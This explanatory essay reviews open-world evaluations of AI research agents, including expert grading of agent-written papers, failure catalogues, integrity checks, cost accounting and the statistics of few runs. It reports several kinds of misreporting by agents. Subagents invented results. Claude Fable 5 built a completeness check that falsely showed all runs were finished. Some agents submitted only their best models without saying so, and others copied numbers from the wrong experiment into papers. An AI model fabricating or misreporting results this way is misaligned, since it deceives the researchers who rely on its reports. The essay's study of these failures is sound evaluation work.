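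### Two questions, six days

Both human papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first, by a group that included David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, is about the "personas" of language models, which are stable patterns in how the models behave. The agent had to find out whether a persona can be described as a position in a space of traits, and whether it can be controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

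The second paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and others, concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only when accuracy had fallen, not whenever the data changed, and that would work before anyone knew the correct answers. The alarm also had to rely on something specific to this kind of model.

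The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the app evaluation. It had a Linux computer, the open internet, rented GPUs and $3,000 in API credit, and it could check its remaining time and money at any time. It could get feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form.

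People intervened in three ways. They patched an OpenClaw bug that crashed sessions, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite because the first versions were very hard to understand.

The team counts five runs. The first two were pilots on the same questions with the model's reasoning turned off, and the team thought the results too weak to send to the graders. After the two main runs, the team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results.

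### The grades and the reasons for them

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6, reject | 1 of 6, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Nguyen objected mainly to the logic of the TabPFN paper. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none gave a better alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, but added that in his experience those signals don't work, so the agent's individual negative results were probably right. The paper also recommended an alarm that did not use the model's internals, but Nguyen judged that it copied one earlier method or used a fraction of another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,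 this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and only 0.60 on real ones.

Africa could find no principle behind the Personas agent's choice of traits, which were formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. By the paper's own account, changing the weights also worked no better than an existing method of similar capacity. Africa considered one result significant, which was that a model can take on the style of a misaligned model without giving misaligned answers.

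The agents handled the practical work well. They ran hundreds of experiments on rented GPUs and produced complete papers. When four GPU machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault and fixed it. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle that needed human help. Both graders were also impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents used little of their reading in the finished papers, which cited 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the human versions.

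The team found no significant reward hacking. Both agents started with more appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. The Personas agent, for example, tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result disproved its main claim. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been instructed to check their work, caught every case.

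### Five failure modes

The CRUX team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs and identified five main causes of failure.

The agents had poor judgment about what publishable research requires. They tested ambitious ideas on small, handmade or artificial datasets and dropped them after a disappointing result. The Personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it saw some encouraging results from the first method, forgot about the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The team had seen the same haste in the pilots, so it barred the agents from writing for the first 48 hours. But a subagent could lift the ban by declaring the exploration sufficient, which made it easy for an agent to stop early.

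The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism, mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One late self-review included a complaint about "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". The AI reviews contained many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made, and in fifteen rounds the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The most lenient outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

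Neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent considered and discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining hundred-plus hours arguing that the alarm it had been asked for could not exist. It could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way, though they used them routinely for other work.

The agents budgeted poorly in every graded run. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its API credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending so much on trying out hypotheses that it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

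The fifth problem was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following rules it acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, which would have disqualified them before review because NeurIPS allows nine. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool, and one agent never used it.

These categories overlap. For example, stopping after five of 42 hours was both bad judgment and a failure to follow instructions. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early belief. The list therefore describes what went wrong more reliably than it identifies five separate defects.

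### What the coauthors had predicted

Before the runs, twelve coauthors answered a survey. They knew the scaffold but not the two research questions.

| Possible outcome | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A grade of at least weak accept | Median chance of 30% | Two rejections |
| A defensible new answer, or one that impresses the grader, in a paper that still falls short | Median chance of 60% | Debatable: the graders liked some hypotheses and minor findings |
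| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
| A loop of errors the agent can't escape | 9 of 11 | No |
| Obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Yes |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | None found |
| Lies about an experiment | 4 of 11 | Only by subagents, and corrected |
| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | No, though one agent put an access token in its code repository |

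Most of the coauthors were too pessimistic about the engineering, and many were too pessimistic about honesty. They were more accurate about why the papers would fail, with seven of the twelve naming creativity and judgment as the most likely cause. The two rejections are weak evidence about whether 30% was a good forecast, because two papers with independent 30% chances of acceptance would both be rejected 49% of the time.

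### How far to trust the verdict

Both graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and are coauthors of the evaluation. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a remark he would have left out of a real review. Still, most of the graders' objections were specific enough for another expert to check, and the AI reviewers had already made many of them. The AI reviews only partly support those objections, because the agents produced no good papers, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

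Grading a human paper under the same conditions would have helped to show how harsh the graders were. Other experts could also repeat the grading, but in August they could do so only for the Personas paper, because the team was withholding the TabPFN agent's paper and logs until the human study was public.

The OpenClaw bug could have lowered the quality of the work. After each crash, the scaffold restarted the agent with a short summary, so it lost much of what it had been tracking. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it mattered, because the two papers were similarly poor. That argument is weak, since there were only two runs and the one with more crashes got the lower grade.

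The repeat in Codex is better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol again ran experiments that were too small and made no novel contribution, although it found a dataset with real changes in it. However, the team made this assessment itself, since the published expert reviews cover only the two Opus papers. The team also spent much less effort tuning the Codex scaffold. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay objected that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough depend on the scaffold as well as the model. The team did ask Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold after the pilots, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the basic problems.

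The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed to find an answer. This requirement may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards claiming that no answer existed, but it doesn't explain why the agent gave up on every approach while it still had most of its time and money.

Some of the core team are publicly known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and the evaluation's result fits this view. They disclosed the view and recruited coauthors who disagree with it. Kapoor and Narayanan would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators". The rejections are fairly secure, since even the agents' own reviewing subagents, which were milder than the two experts, mostly returned a "Weak Reject". The team's views could more easily have influenced its explanation for the rejections.

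### Nine agents and 135 papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues ran a larger test, published in October 2026 as *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. In one, the agent had to find out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups.

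The scientists also said what a successful follow-up would need to establish. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into detailed task descriptions and checklists, which the scientists then corrected. GPT-6 Astra, rather than the scientists, graded each paper four times, with access to the agent's code and logs. It checked whether the paper was honest, whether the agent had delivered everything required, and whether the work met the scientist's conditions for success.

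None of the 135 papers passed all three checks, and 114 failed the first. Only one was both honest and complete. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed.

| Model | Honest | Complete | Met at least 90% of the success conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

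The zero for the full test hides differences between the agents, because a paper failed if it missed a single item. In 128 papers, the agent left out or skimped on a required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. These lapses matter, but they differ from getting the science wrong. With a 90% threshold, four of GPT-6 Astra's papers came close to what the scientists wanted. Still, 83 of the 135 papers missed scientific targets the scientists had stated in advance.

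Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found behavior much like that in CRUX. In 58 runs the agent was too easily satisfied with its own work, and in 34 it noticed a shortfall and wrote it up instead of fixing it. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but omitted four of them from the program that launched the runs. It then based its completeness check on that program's list instead of the plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were finished.

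Lee and colleagues set no time limit and restarted agents up to five times, but an agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro typically worked for 19.5 hours and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra took 1.3 hours and did best. This fits the CRUX team's guess that extra days would only have produced longer papers. But the agents decided when to stop, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a good agent had to keep working.

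### Why the findings on honesty differ

Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues (CRUX) found that it reported its failures honestly, but Lee and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*) failed all 15 of its papers for integrity. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as a violation. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more impressive, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between the paper and the records. For example, an agent that reports ten repetitions when it ran nine would fail Lee and colleagues' test but not necessarily the CRUX one.

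In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues examined the failures in the *Into the Unknown* papers. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers against the agent's files. Of the 53 results that lacked proper support, 47 appeared in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are of this kind. For example, one paper reported that a method increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.57, but in the files 1.57 was the time in seconds that a step took.

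The other six numbers were missing from the files, though the agent may have calculated them without saving them. The official grades also contain little sign of outright cheating. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code, but only 1% of the checks for results typed directly into the program.

The remedy depends on whether the agent invented a number or copied it from the wrong line, though the difference may not matter to a reader who relies on the number. An agent that invents results needs different training or closer monitoring, whereas software that inserted numbers into the paper directly from the result files would prevent most copying errors. The CRUX agents came closer to this by supplying a script to reproduce every result in the paper. Kirgis and colleagues don't describe tracing individual numbers as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did, so the agents' two papers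 may still contain some misplaced numbers.

The count of 114 failures also depends on the judge, and might have been considerably lower with a different one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12 for integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert. Both judges found OpenAI's agents the most honest, so GPT-6 Astra's good results are not simply due to it favouring itself.

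The task may matter as well, because an agent has more to gain from picking its luckiest run when a number decides the result than when an expert reads the whole argument. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe Epoch AI's *InnovationEval*, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Most of the improvement disappeared without this selection.

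### Forty-five patterns of failure

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed catalogue of such failures. The researchers turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks, 70 of which had no numerical target. Each task described what was known and what puzzle remained, but not how the original researchers had solved it. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. Unlike in a shadow evaluation, the original findings were public, so an agent might have found them online or known them from training.

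Experts read complete runs and grouped the faults they found until no new kinds appeared, for a total of 45 kinds. An AI judge with access to all of an agent's files then checked the 800 runs for these faults. On 50 runs that people had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler judge that read only the transcript scored 0.53, presumably because it could not compare the report with the code and data. The experts had refined the list on a sample of 50 runs described in the same way, apparently the same ones, so agreement on the other runs may be somewhat lower.

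Fei and colleagues trace the 45 patterns to one weakness, the lack of what they call a "metacognitive loop". The agents don't reliably check their output against their findings, revise it when the two disagree, or question whether the whole approach was sound. This fits the failure to start again in CRUX and the lenient self-checks in *Into the Unknown*.

They also argue that the weakness lies in the models, not the scaffolds, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. Their design can't establish that, because no model ran in more than one scaffold and six of the eight ran in Claude Code. The results therefore don't show what effect changing only the scaffold would have. They acknowledge that they did not test whether organising the agents better would help. The strongest Claude model they tested was Opus 4.8, and the only OpenAI model was GPT-5 mini.

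### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluation with more papers, better scaffolds, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is difficult to test fairly because Anthropic limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The team was trying to get suitable access. They had apparently published no results by early December 2026, so there is still no expert grade for a shadow paper by any model newer than Opus 4.8.

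The *Into the Unknown* results suggest that a repeat of the shadow evaluation might turn out differently. Opus 4.8 met the integrity standard in none of its 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, met it in 11 and also came much closer to meeting the scientists' conditions. However, the tasks in *Into the Unknown* came with a direction and a list of requirements, which an agent in a shadow evaluation has to work out for itself.

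*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives the agents even more freedom, but its evidence comes from AI reviewers. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder each reviewed five agent-written papers twice. Gemini's reviews rated all five good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder's were less favorable, and two of its ten recommended outright rejection. Neither model clearly recommended any paper for a conference's main track. Gemini rated correctness at 4.4 out of 5 and novelty at 3.0, while Muse Wonder rated them at 3.8 and 2.2. Both rated clarity lower than novelty. Africa and Nguyen also criticized unclear writing, but they had much more serious doubts about whether the agents' conclusions followed from the experiments.

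## What the evaluations cost and how to compare the figures

Most reports of open-world evaluations give only the API cost, which is the developer's charge for the tokens used, but people's time can cost more. In the second CRUX evaluation, the two graded agents used about $2,200 worth of tokens in total, and Kirgis and colleagues then spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs. At $50 an hour, a low rate for researchers, the reading alone would cost over twice as much as the tokens.

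### The published figures

Kapoor and colleagues give a cost for eight of the ten projects in their survey.

| Project | Reported cost | What it seems to cover | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C compiler | About $20,000 | Tokens for two weeks of Claude Opus 4.6 | Carlini's work on the tests, attempts with earlier models |
| Cursor's browser | $10,000–50,000 | An estimate based on about 3 billion tokens | Probably most of the tokens |
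| vinext | About $1,100 | Tokens | An engineer's week |
| OpenAI's design tool | About $200 | Tokens for a 25-hour run | Set-up and review |
| AI Village | About $50,000 a year | Probably model use | Probably staff |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Under $100 | Perhaps one night's run | Probably the GPU time for the full two days |
| Ho's office tasks | $20–200 a month | A subscription | Ho's time |
| Training a transformer to act as a computer | $20–200 a month | A subscription | The researchers' guidance |
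| Claude Plays Pokémon, Project Vend | Not disclosed | | |

The people who did the work confirm two of these figures. Carlini reports spending just under $20,000 on 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. Faulkner gives a figure of $1,100 for vinext in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*. According to *Cloudflare Vinext*, he used Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 800 sessions, which works out to less than $1.40 a session, compared with about $10 for Carlini's.

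The browser estimate is almost certainly too low. Lin gives no dollar figure but writes that the agents used "trillions of tokens", hundreds of times the survey's 3 billion. In January, he showed Willison a screen on which one machine, working only on the part of the browser that handles page styling, had used 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours. At that rate, the six or seven machines needed for 2,000 agents would use roughly 330 billion tokens in a week, and about a trillion over the three weeks of the research project.

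The survey's estimate implies a price of roughly $3 to $17 per million tokens, so 330 billion tokens would cost at least $1 million. The total at list prices may have been much lower, because developers give a large discount on input that a model has recently processed, but a figure as low as $50,000 seems implausible. Cursor gave Lin what R&D World calls an "essentially unlimited token budget".

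Karpathy's figure of under $100 is plausible for a night of about 100 five-minute experiments. The 11% improvement, however, came from 700 experiments. If those also took five minutes each, they used at least 58 hours of GPU time. At $2.50 an hour, a typical rental rate for the kind of GPU he used, that would cost about $146, not including tokens.

The AI Village figure is probably out of date because the Village now has many more agents running for many more hours. Newer models may use fewer tokens for the same work or cost less per token, but they would have to be far cheaper to keep the bill at $50,000.

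The costs that Kapoor and colleagues report range from $20 for a subscription to $50,000 for the browser, a factor of 2,500. They describe the range as four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, which would be right if the browser actually cost $200,000 or more. They also found no clear relationship between cost and difficulty, which isn't surprising when the figures cover such different things.

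### A common account

A fair comparison would need the same seven items for every evaluation:

| Item | What to count | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model use | All tokens, including those of helper agents, simulated users and AI judges | 2.14 billion tokens for the compiler |
| Other computing | GPUs, rented machines, paid services | GPUs for the CRUX research papers |
| Set-up labour | Hours spent on accounts, tools, tests and instructions | Eight hours for the CRUX app |
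| Dry runs | Tokens and hours for rehearsals | Two before the CRUX app |
| Supervision | Hours spent on checks, approvals and interventions | Daily checks on the CRUX app |
| Failed attempts | Every earlier or abandoned run | Carlini's compilers from earlier Claude models |
| Expert review | Hours spent grading the work and reading logs | Over a hundred hours on the CRUX papers' logs |

Reporting labour in hours is best, because pay varies so much between a student and a senior engineer. Readers can then apply their own rate.

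*Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of the software around robot-controlling agents, comes closer to this standard than most. It reports $95,600 in logged API charges, or more than $120,000 with earlier batches included, and separately reports more than 28,000 hours of GPU time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices the same type of GPU at $2.50 an hour, which would add about $70,000. At that rate, the logged API charges are only about half of the computing cost.

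Grading an agent's work can cost more than the work itself, even when an AI does the grading. Hugging Face puts the token cost of one attempt with OpenAI's o1 at $400 in PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published AI research. Grading the attempt cost $66 with the smaller model o3-mini but would have cost about $830 with o1.

### Subscriptions, free access and falling prices

Even two complete accounts may not be comparable, because people pay very different prices for the same tokens. A subscription costs the same whether its owner uses it for an hour or all month. Ho spent at most three hours on his three tasks, so most of his monthly fee paid for other things. Subscriptions can also be cheaper than paying by the token. Amplifying lists a $200 monthly plan from Cursor that includes $400 of API use, so an experiment that used up the allowance would cost $200 by subscription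 but $400 by the token.

Staff at an AI developer may pay nothing to use its models. The $20,000 Carlini reports is what an outsider would have paid, and Anthropic's own cost of running the model could be quite different. The list price is more useful to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. But free access affects what people attempt, and few outsiders would spend $20,000 on a compiler experiment.

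Prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). A similar cut would reduce the compiler's bill from $20,000 to $4,000 without any change in the agents' ability. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, calculates some of its costs from introductory or promotional prices, so the same runs may cost more later. It gives no price for models that the testers ran on their own machines, though those runs weren't necessarily free.

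Evaluators can largely solve this problem by publishing token counts along with the dollar figure, as Carlini did. Anyone can then recalculate the cost at current prices. It helps to list input, discounted input and output separately because their prices differ, with output costing several times as much per token as input.

### Ten days of waiting for Apple

The CRUX app has the most detailed account of any project in the survey, and its headline figure of $1,000 is mostly the cost of waiting. The agent spent $25 on building and submitting the app and about $975 on checking whether Apple had replied. (The team's chart gives an exact total of $991.)

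The agent woke every five minutes for ten days, making 2,880 checks at an average of about $0.34 each. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every 30 minutes. At that interval and the same price per check, 480 checks would have cost about $163, and the whole app would have cost under $200. The review took ten days, so learning the result 25 minutes later would hardly have mattered.

The average doesn't show how much the hourly cost fell during the run. The agent cut it from $35 to $3 by switching to subagents and shorter memory files. If both rates were steady, a total of $975 means the agent switched after about eight hours of waiting. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

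Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in their essay that the cost could have been far lower, and in the survey they estimate that changes to the scaffold could cut it by a factor of ten. An ordinary program could probably reduce it further by checking the app's status through Apple's developer service and running the agent only when the status changed, since the checks would then use no tokens.

Set-up added eight hours of work and $50 in API costs. At $50 an hour, the labour would cost $400 and bring the project's total to about $1,440, not counting the daily checks, the five interventions and the log analysis. The $25 for building and submitting the app is less than 2% of that total. Someone repeating the evaluation would need to budget for the full cost, but a spammer could submit a thousand simple apps for about $25,000, plus a small amount for checks.

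### Cost per success

A cheap agent that usually fails can be more expensive than a costly one that usually succeeds. The expected cost of one success is:

Cost per success = cost per run ÷ success rate

If a run costs $1,000 and succeeds 25% of the time, one success takes four attempts and costs $4,000 on average. But four attempts would all fail 32% of the time, and someone who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would have to budget for eleven attempts, or $11,000.

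The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of the others. But an agent that fails because it doesn't understand the task will probably fail again for the same reason, so further attempts will add cost without helping. Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. If checking each result takes $200 of an expert's time, the cost per success in the example rises from $4,000 to $4,800.

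*Ten days of measuring agent runs*, a programmer's log, shows the effect on a small scale. The programmer, a Cursor user who spent $1.01 in a week, found that the cost per successful run was 50% higher than the cost per run, which is what the formula gives if one run in three fails.

Nobody can calculate the expected cost per success for most open-world evaluations, because you can't estimate a success rate from a single run. Carlini's $20,000 is the cost of one success with Opus 4.6. If the same set-up would produce a compiler this good only half the time, the expected cost per success is $40,000. Repeating the experiment eight times to estimate the success rate would cost $160,000.

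### What the same money buys on a benchmark

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from the Princeton group behind CRUX, tested nine models on shorter tasks, using nine benchmarks in coding, web use, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The CRUX app cost as much as about 540 of these runs, and the compiler as much as nearly 11,000.

The average cost of testing one model on one benchmark ranged from $13 for the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 for Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites. The team did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, as much as the compiler cost. A later recount, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), found that testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in API fees, less than the CRUX app cost.

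Most of these figures cover only one attempt at each task. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Benchmarks that involve training models or reproducing research are expensive even when run once. One pass through PaperBench's 20 papers costs about $9,500, or $475 per paper. That is closer to the cost of an open-world run than to $1.84.

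The leaderboard's costs also leave out most of the labour. Before the team built shared software, adding a benchmark could take one person a week, and building that software was a large engineering project. The team can reuse the software for each new model, whereas much of the work on an open-world evaluation starts over with each new task.

### Does more money buy better results?

Kapoor and colleagues write that agents keep improving on many real-world tasks as their budgets grow. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because a larger budget can mean a more expensive model, a different scaffold, more reasoning or a longer run.

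Paying for a more expensive model often buys little. These are three of the results from *CRM-Agent-Bench*, which has 555 tasks:

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost of all 555 tasks | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 464 | $16.12 | $0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 459 | $191.00 | $0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 448 | $4.77 | $0.01 |

Opus 5 passed 11 more tasks than Luna for an extra $186, or about $17 for each additional task. Whether this is worth paying depends on what a failure costs. It would be well worth it for a task that involves a large customer's contract, but not for a routine change of address. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better than Opus 5 for less than a tenth of the price, although that price is introductory. These costs exclude the simulator and the AI judge.

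Coding shows a similar pattern. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports mid-2026 scores from Artificial Analysis's coding index. Claude Opus 4.7, at its highest reasoning setting in Claude Code, scored 67 at $4.14 per task. Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63 at $0.44 per task in its fast mode. Amplifying lists the same score for the slower mode at $0.07 per task, so the fast mode cost about six times as much and saved about two minutes per task.

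The scaffold can affect cost as much as the model does. In the leaderboard paper, Kapoor and colleagues report that running Online Mind2Web cost $171 with GPT-5 in one scaffold and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Hugging Face gives the scores as 42% and 40%, which makes the cost per success about $1.36 and $13. Because the models also differ, the scaffold can't be assumed to explain the whole gap. Hugging Face also cites a study by Exgentic that found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks.

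More reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. The leaderboard team compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting failed to improve accuracy in 21. On six of the nine benchmarks, however, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. The extra tokens may not be the cause, since stronger models may work for longer before they stop. The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of extra reasoning.

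Longer runs most clearly help when the agent can measure its progress. In Prime Intellect's offline contest, Claude Fable 5 made about half of its progress after the first day. The agents writing research papers had no score to follow and stopped with most of their budget unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped them.

### Agents and human pay

Carlini writes that the compiler cost "a fraction of what it would cost me to produce this myself". This is probably true, but he doesn't say how much that would be, and the $20,000 doesn't include the time he spent on the tests. The comparison also depends on what counts as the same product. Six months of a professional compiler engineer's work would cost more than $20,000, but the engineer would presumably deliver a compiler that produced much faster programs.

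The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cost $18,000, or about $22.50 for each hour they worked. That is much less than an AI researcher earns per hour, but an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. The two researchers spent perhaps 112 hours between them, so they would have had to earn about $160 an hour to cost as much as the agents. The agents were therefore not obviously cheaper, though they got a much better score.

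The Remote Labor Index gives actual prices for human work. Suppose a client gave Claude Fable 5, which has a success rate of 15.8%, one attempt at each of 100 such projects priced at the median of $200. About 16 would succeed, saving the client about $3,200 in freelancers' fees. The client would save money overall only if the attempts cost less than about $32 each, including the time spent checking the files to find the 16 that were good enough.

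## How much a single run can prove

Most open-world evaluations consist of one run. One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do a task, but it is almost no evidence that the agent usually succeeds or does better than another agent. Carlini's compiler, for example, shows that a team of Opus 4.6 agents, with his tests, can write a C compiler that builds Linux. Someone would have to repeat the task to show that they usually would, and repeat it with another model too, sometimes hundreds of times, to show that Opus 4.6 is better at it.

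### What a few runs allow

An agent with a 5% success rate succeeds in one run out of twenty on average. One success in one run therefore rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Similarly, an agent that succeeds 78% of the time fails twice in a row about 5% of the time, so after two failures in two runs the true rate could still be as high as 78%. In general, the lower limit on the success rate after n straight successes is 0.05^(1/n), and the upper limit after n straight failures is 1 minus that number.

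| Runs, all with the same result | Lowest plausible success rate if all succeed | Highest plausible success rate if all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |

It takes five straight successes to show that an agent succeeds more than half the time, and 29 to show that it succeeds at least 90% of the time. Building 29 compilers at $20,000 each would cost $580,000.

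Two rejected CRUX research papers are too few to rule out that Opus 4.8 usually writes acceptable ones. The logs make that much less likely, because Kirgis and colleagues saw many of the same faults in the graded runs, the two pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting all five runs as failures would lower the upper limit on the success rate to 45%. But the runs differed in model, scaffold and reasoning setting, and experts graded only two of them, so the close reading of the logs is better evidence than the count.

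A long run can also contain enough repeated events to make counting worthwhile. Claudius, for example, had to decide about discounts week after week. But events within a run affect each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief that its computer was faulty influenced its behavior for months, so we learn much less from a thousand of its actions than we would from a thousand separate runs.

### The chance of at least one success

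The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If the runs are independent and each has a success rate of p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is p^k if each run succeeds with probability p. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten successes in a row. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a spammer who submits ten apps and may be content if Apple approves one. A café needs its agent to order the bread correctly every day, which is closer to pass^k.

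Pass@k is also suited to finding the upper limit of what an agent can do. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting it for a large k, or the success rate per dollar, alongside a best-case result where feasible.

Evaluators have to estimate p. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A better estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that include at least one success. If one of ten runs succeeded, half of all possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, while the formula with p = 0.1 gives 41%.

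The formula can also be badly wrong when p is an average over many tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on each of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% at least once in five runs and 0.5% in all five. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. For the same reason, when an agent fails an open-world task once, it is more likely to fail again than its average success rate suggests.

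### Comparing two agents

If two equally good agents each succeed half the time and each attempts a task once, there is a 50% chance that one succeeds and the other fails. Four runs each would be enough to show a difference if one agent succeeded every time and the other never did. If the agents were equally good, four successes in eight runs would all go to the same agent only about 3% of the time. With three runs each, the figure for three successes in six runs is 10%.

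Real differences between agents are usually smaller. An evaluator needs about 390 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 50% success rate. At the CRUX app's $1,000 a run, testing both agents would cost about $780,000.

Benchmarks have this problem too, though on a smaller scale. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one pass through all 500 tasks could score 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than another pass by the same agent. They used three models that anyone can download, all much weaker than today's best, so the range may differ for newer models. Scores still varied when they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions. A lead of two or three points from a single pass may therefore be due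 to chance. Many agent benchmarks still report one run without a margin of error, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025).

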